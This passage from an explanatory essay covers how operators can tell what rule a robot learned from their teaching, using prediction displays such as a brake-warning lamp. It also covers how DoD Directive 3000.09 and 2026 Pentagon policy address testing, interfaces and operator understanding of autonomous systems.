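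Everyone taught without the display first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. But people had already completed a trial round and a quiz, and practice alone would not easily explain why the effects differed so much between learners. Huang and colleagues had people estimate performance on each rule, which is closer to knowing the rule than a feeling of understanding is, but they didn't ask people to predict individual actions in a new setting.

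The display has to be unmistakable. In one study, 17 students taught a real PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. The robot showed its prediction only by turning its head towards a bin, and nobody told the students what that meant. Nine worked it out. The others took the movement for a nod or thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from. Teaching improved only among the nine, and their estimates became more accurate for only one of the two rules. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the head movement was supposed to show the robot's confidence.

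On a vehicle, the equivalent could be a lamp that lights up when the network would brake, while the operator drives. The lamp requires only the network's next command, whereas the mismatch score that Richter and colleagues gave their teachers requires a list of what the robot has learned. The network would need some training first, such as on the first 20 drives.

In the clearing, the lamp would mislead her because it would come on before every stop, whether the network responds to the barrier or to the post, and each correct prediction would make her more confident. But as soon as she drives past a red litter bin and the lamp lights up, or approaches a barrier without a post and it stays dark, she has the result of a contrast test that she ran herself while driving. If the lamp lights up only after she has begun to brake, she should suspect the slowing rule. A warning light is simple compared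 with the other methods, and it seems the most promising for someone who teaches alone in the field. Nobody in these studies tried it on a moving vehicle.

### What the Pentagon requires operators to understand

The best-known official requirements for operators of military systems are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to the forest-track robot or to a drone that inspects power lines.

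For armed systems, the directive requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected against opponents who adapt, and that failures will be rare and limited. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but its general policy sets no maximum failure rate. The 40 clean runs show why such a rate matters, since without one "sufficient confidence" could mean two hours of testing or 150 hours.

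The directive also requires testing of changes made after the first operational tests, and monitoring to detect when a new environment calls for more testing. These requirements are in tension with soldiers teaching robots in the field. On a plain reading, a correction that retrains an armed robot's policy is a change to the system, and the river or forest where the soldier gives it may be a new environment. A short set of contrast tests that soldiers can run themselves would make field teaching easier to reconcile with these requirements, although the directive doesn't propose one.

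It is more specific about the operator's interface, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The interface should also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Data sources and technologies must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to explain them.

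This wording may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written during the review, notes that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. The US government said in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level depends on the situation.

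Operators may have to rely more on predicting what a system will do. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisages a shift from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a human monitors. The Pentagon says that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. A person who monitors an action instead of starting it must not only know what she wants but also recognise in time that the system is about to do something else, as the orchard drone's pilot had to.

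The requirement to show which actions the system will perform comes closest to a requirement that operators correctly understand the learned rule. But a designer can meet it with a label that describes the intended rule instead. The label "the vehicle stops at closed barriers" is easy to understand, but if the vehicle has learned to stop at posts, the label is wrong at every closed barrier without a post.
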